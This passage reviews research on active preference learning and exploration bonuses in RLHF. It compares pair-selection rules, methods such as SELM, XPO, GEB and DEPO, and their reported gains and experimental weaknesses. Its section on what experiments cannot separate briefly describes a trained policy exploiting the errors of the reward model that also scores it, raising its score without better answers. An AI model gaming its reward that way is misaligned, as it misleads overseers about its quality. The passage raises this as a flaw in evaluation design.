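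A constructed example shows how the rules differ. The prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative, and asks for an answer without reasons. Half of the heads give the scores in the first column, and the other half give those in the second.

| Response | Half the heads | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| "Positive sentiment." | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| "Neutral." | 0.5 | 2.0 |
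| An essay about lettuce | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| An answer in the wrong language | −4.5 | −2.0 |

Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature would usually compare the two positive answers, which have the highest average scores and mean the same thing. Infomax would compare the essay with the answer in the wrong language. The heads predict 92% and 5% for that pair, which gives it the largest variance of any pair, but no sensible policy would give either response. Double Thompson sampling would compare "positive" with "Neutral.", and the verdict would settle which answer the policy should prefer.

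In the experiment, double Thompson sampling performed best. It needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the quality that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it kept refining the scores of responses already known to be poor. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that used no uncertainty estimate, but it could get stuck on a wrong ranking. On one prompt, the simulated annotator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time, and the Boltzmann learner ended up ranking the pair wrongly. The double Thompson learner also had the order wrong for a while, but its confidence interval still included the right order, so it kept testing the pair and recovered.

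Passive sampling here probably wasted more comparisons on redundant pairs, whose differences the reward model had already learned, than on lopsided ones. Two simulated verdicts on the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average, which implies an average p(1 − p) of 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25.

The study leaves out the central loop of iterative RLHF because it kept Gemini Nano fixed. Better comparisons therefore improved the ranking of the model's responses but not the responses themselves.

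### Letting the policy learn too

Asghari and colleagues closed that loop two years later. Their policy starts as a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuned without RLHF. The simulated annotator is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scores both responses, converts the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and samples a choice from it. The 200,000 training prompts cover writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, and each gets one comparison. The final measure is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulator prefers the trained policy's response to the starting model's.

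The experiment compares the offline, periodic and online schedules from the first section with a fourth arm, information-directed exploration, which also follows the online schedule. In both the online and information-directed arms, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. The online arm sends two of them to the annotator at random, while the information-directed arm uses the infomax rule, sending the pair whose predicted preference has the highest variance across 100 heads.

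Each of the 100 heads consists of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns. Each head adds both networks' outputs to the ordinary reward estimate. On responses like those already compared, the second network learns to cancel the random one, but on unfamiliar responses the random part remains and the heads' scores spread out. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the reward model's parameters. Selecting pairs also takes little compute, because 16 responses form 120 pairs but need only 16 passes through the large shared network.

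The variance rule favors pairs that meet both requirements for a useful comparison, different features and similar rewards. If the heads' estimates of the reward gap have a small standard deviation s, their predicted preferences have a standard deviation of about p(1 − p)·s, where p is the preference predicted from the average gap. A pair with an average gap of 4 therefore has the same variance as an evenly matched pair only if the heads disagree 14 times as much about its gap.

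For the question about drinking water, the rule chose "positive" and "Neutral.", and a preference between those two bears on the correct answer. The near-duplicates "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." had the lowest variance, and a choice between them shows at most a preference about wording. For a prompt asking why the US government restricted private gold holdings in 1933, the two responses in the lowest-variance pair were almost the same sentence. In the highest-variance pair, one response explained the reason point by point and the other quoted the article. Asghari and colleagues generated these examples before any training, so the variance came entirely from random weights. The variance therefore measures how different two responses are at the start, and it comes to measure what remains unknown only as the labels come in.

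The policy updates use the ordinary reward estimate and ignore uncertainty, both on the labeled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.

### The affirmative nudge

In online training of this kind, performance tends to rise for some number of batches and then fall sharply. One can go back to an earlier checkpoint or lower the learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that both reduced final performance. They fixed the problem by changing one number in the update.

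Suppose the reward model predicts that response Y beats Y′ with probability p. The update raises or lowers the log-probability of Y in proportion to p − ½, and that of Y′ in proportion to ½ − p. At p = 0.9, the signals are +0.4 for Y and −0.4 for Y′. The affirmative nudge adds a small positive constant ε to both signals, so with ε = 0.01 they become +0.41 and −0.39.

Asghari and colleagues report that the nudge works but don't explain why. A possible reason is that it keeps the two signals from canceling. When they cancel, a token that appears in neither response gets no net push in either direction. Such tokens include everything outside the five candidates that the sampling allows at each step. Their probability can still drift upward as a side effect of changes to shared parameters, and only the penalty for leaving the recent average policy limits this drift. With the nudge, the signals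 add up to 2ε, so the sampled text gains a little probability at the expense of everything else.

The nudge has the opposite effect to the exploration bonuses in SELM and XPO, which lower the probability of responses that have already been written. It resembles the anchoring term of Nan and colleagues. Asghari and colleagues can use a term that discourages novelty because their exploration depends on which of the 16 responses get labeled. But if the nudge makes those 16 responses too alike, there is less variety to select from.

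### How much of the gain comes from choosing pairs?

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. This tenfold reduction is the combined effect of fresh responses from an improving policy, small continuous updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs.

The comparison between the last two arms best isolates the effect of choosing pairs, because both use the same schedule, number of samples and nudge. The information-directed arm also has a larger network for its ordinary reward estimate, but Asghari and colleagues tried that in the other arms and saw no improvement. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, the plotted curves for periodic and online RLHF lie above the offline curve but below the information-directed one. Updating the policy more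 often therefore helps, and choosing the pairs helps further. Asghari and colleagues quantify only the total gain, so the tenfold figure doesn't measure the effect of pair selection alone.

They also project a gain of 1,000 times at one million labels, meaning that offline RLHF would need a billion labels to match it. This figure comes from fitting the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's win rate w after n labels. The fitted constant a is the number of labels at which the policy draws level with the starting model, and b controls how fast the remaining gap closes. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at a million together imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the exploring method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million labels would be about 70 times.

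The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data in the experiment. It also assumes that both win rates keep approaching 100%, although a model of fixed size may level off sooner. In the 2024 experiments, every curve flattened, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If the offline method levels off first, the number of labels it needs becomes infinite, and a ratio of label counts becomes a poor measure of how much better the other policy is. The same simulator supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the results don't show whether the savings would hold with human annotators.

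### Where uncertainty is worth reducing

Infomax fell behind in 2024 but worked well in 2026, plausibly because the pool of candidates had changed. Gemini Nano kept producing poor responses at its usual rate, and infomax kept selecting them for labeling. Gemma improved during training, so poor responses became rarer among its 16 samples and the most uncertain pair was more often two good responses.

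*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) offers a theory that fits this explanation, though for a different kind of problem. A learner has a large fixed record of actions in an environment, such as moves through a maze, and can get reward labels for only a few of them. Each label is a number, not a comparison. The learner fits a pessimistic reward model, uses it to fill in the missing rewards, and trains a policy on the completed record.

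They prove that the policy's shortfall is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the fixed record, so no choice of labels can reduce it. The second is proportional to the reward model's uncertainty, averaged over the situations that the *best* policy would encounter, so a label far from anything a good policy would do barely improves the bound. The bound closely resembles the earlier pessimistic guarantee for a fixed dataset.

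Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so their method, SURE, estimates where it would go. After each label it retrains the policy and lists the recorded actions with the highest estimated value. It then calculates how easily the current policy could get from each unlabeled candidate to one of those. The score of a candidate is

ρ · σ²/(1 + σ²),

where ρ is this reachability and σ is the uncertainty about the candidate's reward. A candidate with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01 scores 0.005. A less uncertain one with σ = 0.3 that lies on a likely path, with ρ = 0.2, scores 0.017 and gets the label first. Early value estimates can be wrong, so SURE mixes ρ with the frequency of each action in the original record.

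The table gives the average share of the data, over 50 trials, that had to be labeled before the policy reached 95% of the return it would have with every reward known. The first two tasks are mazes, and HalfCheetah is a simulated running robot.

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Reachability only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2d-Medium | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Maze2d-Large | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
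| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

In the larger maze, labeling whatever was most uncertain saved almost no labels compared with labeling at random. SURE's advantage depends on the target return, though. To reach only 80% of the full return on HalfCheetah, SURE needed 0.30% of the labels and random selection needed 0.36%.

SURE has not been applied to language models, but the two factors have counterparts in RLHF. Sampling from the current policy favors responses that a good policy might give, and the variance across heads measures uncertainty. SURE also shows that a pessimistic reward model need not slow learning. SURE's policy is pessimistic after every label, but the candidates for the next label come from a fixed record, not from that policy's behavior.

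### A useful pair for the reward model can be a poor one for the policy

Researchers agree less about which pairs to choose than these results suggest. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. A near-tie is worth labeling when the reward model might be wrong about it, but choosing pairs by ambiguity alone would also favor "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", which nobody needs to rank.

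Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that large quality gaps between paired responses can work better. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote one response each, and a selection rule picked two of them for a language model to judge. The researchers used the resulting datasets to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. Two of the rules they introduced target pairs with a large quality gap. Double reversed Thompson sampling picks the best response according to one randomly drawn reward function and the worst according to another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the chance that one response beats the other.

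| Selection rule | Gain of the DPO policy | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The first column averages four benchmarks, including mathematics and truthfulness, and the second uses RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. Both show improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as noise. Infomax was therefore about as good as random pairs for the reward model but clearly worse for DPO. The DPO policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either of the large-gap rules beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

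DPO trains the policy directly on the labeled pair. If both responses are good, it lowers the probability of a good response based on one noisy label. Asghari and colleagues avoid most of this conflict by using a separate reward model. They send the uncertain pair to the annotator and use the label to train the reward model, which then supplies pairs with a large reward gap for training the policy, without more labels. When they updated the policy without a reward model, the results were not competitive.

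This may also help explain why *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs when it tested active selection in online DPO on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The selection rule also took about 20 times as long per cycle. It picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are most random, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Neither step measures how uncertain the reward is. A policy can be random because many answers are equally good, and a large estimated gap may already be well established. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against choosing pairs by disagreement between heads.

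Selection did help Oh and colleagues in one respect. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random pairs sometimes badly damaged the model's general abilities. Scores on standard benchmarks fell by about 10 points on average, and the drop varied widely between runs. Selected pairs left the model's general abilities almost unchanged. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models.

### Responses that never turn up

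A selection rule can only choose from the responses the policy samples. In the earlier three-response example, a round of 100 pairs from the pessimistic policy had a 72% chance of containing no comparison between the unfamiliar response C and another response. If the same policy generates 16 responses to each prompt and the rule picks C whenever it appears, that chance falls to about 7%. Selecting from a larger sample can therefore undo much of the damage from pessimism.

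But drawing 16 responses instead of 2 makes a rare response turn up at most eight times as often. In Xie and colleagues' two-response problem, the expected wait for the rare response at β = 0.01 drops from about 134,000 comparisons to about 17,000, and it still grows exponentially as β shrinks. The earlier rule of thumb for when passive sampling may miss a valuable response barely changes. For a reward gain of 1 and 1.4 million comparisons, the threshold for β falls from 0.067 to 0.059.

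A kind of answer that the policy gives once in a billion attempts would probably not appear even among 3.2 million responses (16 samples for each of 200,000 prompts). Developers can widen the pool with an enhancer or with responses from other models. Melikidze and colleagues used 30 models, which produced more variety than one policy would, but every prompt then required 30 responses, of which the annotator judged only two. They suggest predicting which models are worth querying before generating any responses.

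## How much do exploration bonuses improve trained models?

Exploration bonuses add almost no compute to training, so several teams have tested them on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fair baseline is online DPO with the same labeling rounds but no bonus. On general prompts, most reported gains over that baseline are between 0 and 5 percentage points, and two runs of the same method can differ by 1 or 2 points.

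### Six bonuses in one trial

Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, testing SELM, XPO, VPO and three versions of their own bonus, GEB, against online DPO. They used each method to train a Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, provided the preference labels in place of annotators and also scored the final policies on new prompts. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat the starting model's.

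| Method (KL penalty) | Mistral, one run | Mistral, mean of five | Llama-3, one run | Llama-3, mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.42% | 77.5% | 73.11% | 72.9% |
| SELM | 77.56% | – | 74.19% | – |
| XPO | 79.71% | – | 72.40% | – |
| VPO | 78.57% | – | 71.61% | – |
| GEB with −π | 81.00% | 80.6% | 74.34% | 73.9% |
| GEB with 1/π | 80.00% | 79.7% | 74.76% | 74.4% |
| GEB with arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71% | 79.6% | 74.98% | 74.6% |

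The three older bonuses don't reliably beat DPO. XPO is the best of them on Mistral but falls below DPO on Llama-3, while SELM does the reverse. Li and colleagues describe SELM and XPO as using the same bonus formula, and the trial trains every method the same way. The gap of about 2 points between them, which changes direction from one model to the other, is therefore probably due to random variation and small differences in implementation.

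The standard deviation between repeated runs of the same method was 0.9 to 1.3 points, so two single runs of one method differ by more than 1.5 points about a third of the time. None of the older bonuses differed from DPO by more than 1.5 points. Li and colleagues repeated only DPO and GEB, and GEB still led by 2.1 to 3.1 points on Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 on Llama-3. Five of these six differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Under the Bradley–Terry model, leads of this size mean that GEB's policy would beat DPO's in roughly 51% to 55% of direct comparisons.

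Tuning gave GEB an advantage over DPO. Li and colleagues tried five bonus weights, from 1 down to 10⁻⁸, and reported the best result, whereas DPO has no such weight. Given the variation above, the best of five identical runs would beat an average run by about 1.3 points. The actual advantage seems to have been smaller, since GEB's five-run averages are less than half a point below its single-run results.

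It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from exploration. Because GEB's bonus covers only rejected responses, it also strengthens DPO's push to make those responses less likely. When Li and colleagues computed the bonus on all responses, the −π version's win rate on Mistral fell from 81.0% to 79.8%, about halfway to DPO's win rate. Using only rejected responses gave better results in all nine of their comparisons.

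The GEB formulas are also odd when applied to whole responses. A 300-token response with a probability of 70% per token has a total probability below 10⁻⁴⁶. At that size, −π gives almost no push and 1/π gives an enormous one. The third formula, arctanh(1 − π), is approximately −½ log π plus a constant, which is the SELM and XPO bonus at half weight. Yet all three versions trained stably and scored about the same, so the code probably uses a rescaled probability that the theory doesn't cover.

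The trial gives some support to the argument that the textbook bonus fails. Under the KL penalty, where the bonus should cancel out, its results match DPO's exactly. With the Hellinger distance, where it should favor familiar responses, it did worse than DPO by 1.2 points on Mistral and 2.9 on Llama-3. The effect should be stronger with the forward KL divergence, but the bonus lost 3.6 points on Mistral and gained 0.6 on Llama-3.

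### Chat, mathematics and variety

Li and colleagues also tested on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, using length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. They ran these tests only on the Llama-3 model and left out SELM, XPO and VPO.

| Method (KL penalty) | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 25.7% | 67.6% |
| GEB with −π | 28.3% | 69.2% |
| GEB with 1/π | 26.1% | 68.4% |
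| GEB with arctanh(1 − π) | 24.9% | 71.0% |

The version that did best on mathematics did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. The standard error is about 1.5 points on AlpacaEval and 2 points on MATH-500. At most, these results suggest that GEB doesn't harm the model's other abilities.

If a bonus works by producing more varied responses, we should see that variety in the responses. Li and colleagues measured the share of word sequences in the last round's responses that were distinct, and it was nearly the same with DPO and GEB. For two-word sequences, the share was 27.0% with DPO and 26.9% to 27.4% with GEB. For four-word sequences, it was 84.2% with DPO and 84.2% to 84.5% with GEB. These counts mostly reflect wording, so they can stay the same when a policy gives a new kind of answer, and they can change when only the phrasing does. Li and colleagues also found that GEB policies wrote more responses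 that were unlikely under the reference policy.

### Problems the starting model usually fails

A bonus should help most when good answers exist but the policy rarely writes them. To test this, Li and colleagues took DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and removed the 5,000 or so that their reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts. They trained on the other 12,000. A program checked the answers, and each training pair had one correct and one wrong response. They measured Pass@16, the share of test problems that a policy solves at least once in 16 attempts.

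| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 89.80% | 57.78% | 23.23% | 56.94% |
| GEB with −π | 92.80% | 64.59% | 28.23% | 61.87% |
| GEB with 1/π | 93.00% | 65.78% | 29.48% | 62.75% |
| GEB with arctanh(1 − π) | 92.80% | 64.59% | 29.38% | 62.26% |

The average gain of 5 to 6 points is larger than most of the gains on general prompts. This is to be expected, because the policy's usual answers to these problems are wrong, whereas most of its usual answers to general prompts are acceptable and moving away from them loses some quality.

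The other reason is that the policy has to produce a correct answer before that answer can be part of a training pair. Suppose a policy solves a problem 1% of the time. Two samples then include one correct and one wrong response about 2% of the time. Raising the success rate to 2% roughly doubles the number of these useful pairs, so a small early gain can grow over later rounds.

Li and colleagues also simulated an extreme version with 1,000 possible responses, where the starting policy almost never gave the best one. After 5,000 training steps of 32 pairs each, DPO had settled on an inferior response because it had never sampled the best one, while all three versions of GEB had found it.

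The math experiment is less extreme than that, because failing a problem twice is weak evidence that a model rarely solves it. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 49% chance of failing it twice, which keeps the problem in the training set.

Pass@16 also favors variety. If a policy's chance of solving a problem on each attempt rises from 5% to 10%, its Pass@16 rises from 56% to 81%, although it still fails 90% of attempts. The result shows that GEB policies find a correct answer within 16 tries more often, but not that a user who asks once would notice a difference.

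The AIME gain is also only one or two problems, since the 2025 exams contain 30 in total, and the paper reports no error bars. DPO was the only baseline, so we don't know whether SELM or XPO would have done as well.

Results differed in an experiment with code, which trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on problems from LiveCodeBench. The program that passed more tests won each comparison. After three rounds, DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, against 57.6% for DPO, and 18.8% of medium ones, against 14.5%. On hard problems, where exploration should matter most, it solved 9.7%, against 8.7%. One possible explanation for this small gain is that two programs for a hard problem often both fail, so comparing them teaches the model little.

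### The gains in each method's own paper

The headline numbers in these papers are often gains over the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that SELM raised Zephyr's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 16.2 points, compared with 14.2 for DPO without a bonus.

The SELM, VPO and COPO experiments share one setup, with about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and a small ranking model, PairRM, instead of annotators. The XPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter preference model and 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The table gives each method's lead over online DPO after each round, in points of length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

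| Method and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final win rate (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr | 0.0 | −0.3 | +2.1 | 24.3% (22.2%) |
| SELM, Llama-3-Instruct | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.5 | 34.7% (33.2%) |
| XPO, Llama-3 | −1.1 | +1.0 | +2.0 | 29.4% (27.3%) |
| VPO, Zephyr | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 22.2% (22.2%) |
| COPO, Zephyr | +5.9 | +5.1 | +4.7 | 26.9% (22.2%) |
| COPO, Llama-3-Instruct | +2.8 | +0.4 | +2.4 | 35.5% (33.2%) |

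In round 1 (the first column), the starting model writes the new responses for every method, so a bonus can change how the policy learns from the data but can't have improved the data yet. A gain from exploration should therefore start near zero and grow. SELM and XPO fit that pattern, though they were run for only three rounds. COPO's lead on Zephyr is largest in round 1 and then shrinks, so most of it probably has another cause. VPO's lead is gone by round 2.

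XPO's result is especially informative because its developers reduced the bonus weight each round and set it to zero in the third and final round. In that round, XPO and DPO used the same loss but different data. The earlier bonuses may still have affected the final policy's parameters, and XPO's developers warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds.

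The baselines vary in quality. Zhang and colleagues tuned DPO's batch size, learning rate and number of rounds, then trained SELM with the same settings, which if anything favors DPO. They also averaged three runs. VPO's developers compared their method with those published DPO results instead of rerunning DPO, and COPO's baseline figures exactly match the same table. When a baseline comes from another paper, any difference in software or evaluation would look like a gain or loss from the bonus.

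### The 2026 comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares its method, DEPO, with DPO, XPO and SE-POPO, training each for three rounds from the same Llama-3 model as in the original XPO experiments. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 36.1% for DPO, 38.2% for XPO, 40.1% for SE-POPO and 41.6% for DEPO, with error margins of 0.6 or 0.7 points. XPO's 2.1-point lead over DPO is almost exactly the lead found in the original experiments. The gap between DPO and DEPO was much smaller, at 72.5% to 74.1%, on new prompts from the training distribution, scored by the reward model that had supplied the labels.

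Starting from the same Llama-3 model, three rounds of DPO reached 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2 in XPO's experiments, 36.1% in DEPO's and 25.7% in the trial by Li and colleagues. The three teams used different reward models as annotators, among other differences. These choices changed the result by about 10 points, about twice the largest gain from any bonus.

DEPO's gain also depends on its bonus weight. On prompts from the training distribution, its win rate was slightly below DPO's at both a tenth of the chosen weight (72.2%) and twice the chosen weight (72.4%). At the lower weight, its average reward was −3.89, against −2.36 for DPO, which is strange because a very small bonus should behave like no bonus.

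DEPO's developers measured whether the comparisons became more varied, which would be the most direct evidence of exploration. They report that the ten most common directions in the 512-dimensional feature space accounted for 69% of the variation in DPO's pairs and 59% in DEPO's. The reported "effective dimension" was 73% of the maximum for DPO and 81% for DEPO. Both measures suggest that DEPO's pairs were more varied, but the two sets of figures can't both be right. If ten directions account for 69% of the variation in DPO's pairs, the developers' formula gives an effective dimension of at most 21, which is 4% of 512.

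In the trial by Nan and colleagues, XPO finished almost 7 points behind INPO, which has no exploration bonus. The two methods also have different losses, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of exploration, but it shows that other design choices can matter more. In each of these three trials, the team's own method achieved the best overall result.

### What the experiments can't separate

In all of these experiments, a program or a trained model supplied the labels. That makes experiments affordable, but a reward model is more consistent than people and has its own biases. When the same model also scores the final policy, as in the main test by Li and colleagues, exploiting the model's errors raises the policy's score. An exploring policy might find more of those errors, so its lead could grow even if its responses were no better.

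Length is one such bias. COPO's final round on Zephyr raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate by a point but lowered the length-corrected one, as the average answer length grew from 1,655 to 1,739. COPO's developers suspect that their bonus encourages longer answers because these are more likely to look new. Length can't explain SELM's gain on Zephyr, though, because SELM's final answers were slightly shorter than DPO's.

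Three rounds also leave little time for an exploration bonus to help, since only the second and third can use data from a policy trained with it. In theory, optimism helps in long runs, where passive sampling keeps missing a good response. A short trial could therefore understate the benefit, while a change in the loss unrelated to exploration would show its full effect right away.

### A test that would isolate exploration

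A clean experiment would compare the data the methods collect, separately from the policies they train. One group of runs would collect comparisons by passive online sampling, and another would use the bonus. Both groups would start from the same model and get the same prompts, number of labels, number of generated responses and amount of training compute. The experimenters would then discard the trained policies and train new ones from the starting model on each group's comparisons, using the plain DPO loss. Any difference between the new policies would come from the data. Training another policy with the bonus on the passively collected data would show how much the change in the loss contributes by itself.

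The number of responses generated matters in these comparisons because sampling more responses is itself a way of exploring. XPO's developers also tested a DPO model from *RLHF Workflow* that uses the best and worst of eight responses. That model generated four times as many responses as XPO and scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7% against 29.4%) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1% against 27.2%).

DPO should get as many tuning runs as the bonus method, and both should be tuned on separate validation prompts. The final judge should differ from the annotator, and ideally both would be people. If results vary between runs by 1.1 points, as in the trial by Li and colleagues, an experiment needs about 19 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. For a 2-point difference, five or six runs per method are enough.

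Running the experiment at several values of β would also test the theory's clearest prediction, that the advantage over passive sampling grows as β shrinks. DEPO's developers tried 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 with DEPO and found little difference, but they did not vary β for the DPO baseline.
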